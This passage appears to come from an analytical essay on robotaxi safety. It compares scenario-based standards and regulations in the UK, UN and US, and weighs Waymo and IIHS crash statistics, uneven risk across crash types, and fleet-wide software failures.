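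ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based testing, applies the same two conditions more generally. It divides dangers into those that affect perception, those that come from surrounding traffic and those that affect control of the vehicle. Testers can use recorded traffic to estimate which speeds and gaps are foreseeable, then look for the worst outcome within that range, much as an adversarial search does within its constraint set. This approach has the same weakness as the research criteria for hard scenes, because somebody has to choose the boundary. For example, most people would call a flooded road foreseeable, but it does not clearly fit in a table of speeds and gaps.

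In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems that relies less on a fixed list of scenes. Developers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and authorities check it through audits, tests and monitoring after deployment. This approach can cover more kinds of scene, but it depends more on whether the developer thought of them.

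The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that set both an individual standard, that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and an average one, that roads become safer overall. A fleet could meet the average standard without meeting the individual one. With its crash rate, Waymo might well make a city safer, but a careful driver who had noticed the floodwater in San Antonio would have stopped.

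In the United States, NHTSA has announced that it is working on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, and in July 2026 it said it was speeding up the work. In a notice of 31 July, it summarised its activity and asked for comments on separate interim guidance for exemptions that allow commercial deployment. NHTSA (2026) later extended the comment period by 30 days. The announcements do not specify which unusual scenes the standards will cover.

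None of these rules limits average or worst-case prediction error. They assess what the vehicle does, which also works for end-to-end systems. A developer may use prediction errors as evidence in a safety case. But a vehicle could pass despite a large adversarial prediction error if its planner handled the bad forecasts safely, or fail despite a very small one because it ignored a stop arm.

### Judging a fleet by average harm

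The case for judging robotaxis by averages is that fewer people get hurt. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, welcomed the IIHS study in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. He argued that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. By this argument, a regulator who had kept the cars off the road until they could handle every flood and fire engine would have allowed most of those crashes to happen.

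That number is too high because not every robotaxi mile replaced a mile of human driving. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty and replaced nothing, human drivers would have had about 614 injury crashes on the remaining miles, compared with about 183 for Waymo's cars on all of their miles. The number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to 431, but Waymo's total would still be 70% lower than the human total.

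Crash statistics leave out much of the harm from unusual failures. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and the patient gets worse, neither data set records a crash. Streetsblog makes this point about blocked emergency vehicles, blocked bicycle lanes and school buses. Someone who judges robotaxis by averages should want to count these harms too. The total might still favour robotaxis by a wide margin, but the published crash rates cannot show this because they measure only collisions.

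The use of human drivers as the benchmark is also open to dispute. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" a standard that is better than nothing but still unacceptable. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo likewise says its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that before release, through its own safety case.

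### Who bears the remaining risk

An average reduction in crashes can be spread unevenly across crash types. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes (88 of about 183). In IIHS data on two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that difference could be due to chance.

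Drivers behind a robotaxi therefore seem to benefit less than drivers who meet one at a junction. Needless braking, which a false forecast can cause, might explain some of this difference, but the crash counts do not record whether the robotaxis were slowing, or why. Human drivers also hit stationary cars through their own error.

The two sources differ on cyclists. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found a crash rate 19% higher than for human drivers, but that figure comes from just three crashes and is compatible with anything from 62% fewer to 269% more. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, based on nine crashes over a longer period and a different benchmark. Waymo's is the better evidence on injuries, but the difference between the two results shows that an overall reduction of 68% reveals little about a particular group.

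Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Of the crashes with an empty car, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with an occupied car. Part of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from cars being empty, which benefits the public but doesn't make a ride safer for a passenger.

### Whether the risk grows with the fleet

Waymo's injury crashes have grown more slowly than its mileage. Between the editions for December 2025 and June 2026, the total rose from about 122 to 183, while the rate fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles. Adding Atlanta changed the mix of cities a little, but there is no evidence in these figures that ordinary crashes become more frequent per mile as the fleet expands.

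Rare failures may affect many robotaxis at once because the cars share software. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but thousands of Waymo cars had the same flood defect simultaneously. If a storm flooded many roads, many of those cars could fail on the same evening. Engadget describes a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. Blockages can also increase faster than fleet size, since traffic can usually get round one stopped car but not ten at the same junction.

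Shared software also has the advantage that after one car drives into floodwater, the developer can change how every car in the fleet responds, whereas human drivers learn almost nothing from another driver's mistake. Whether the fleet becomes safer in unusual scenes then depends on developers correcting such faults faster than expansion exposes new ones.

Nobody outside the companies can currently measure reliably how often robotaxis fail at emergency scenes. NHTSA's crash reports do not cover every blocked ambulance, and companies do not have to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not, which makes it impossible to calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location. To show whether the failure rate at emergency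 scenes is rising or falling, companies would also have to report how many such scenes their cars encountered, including those they handled correctly.
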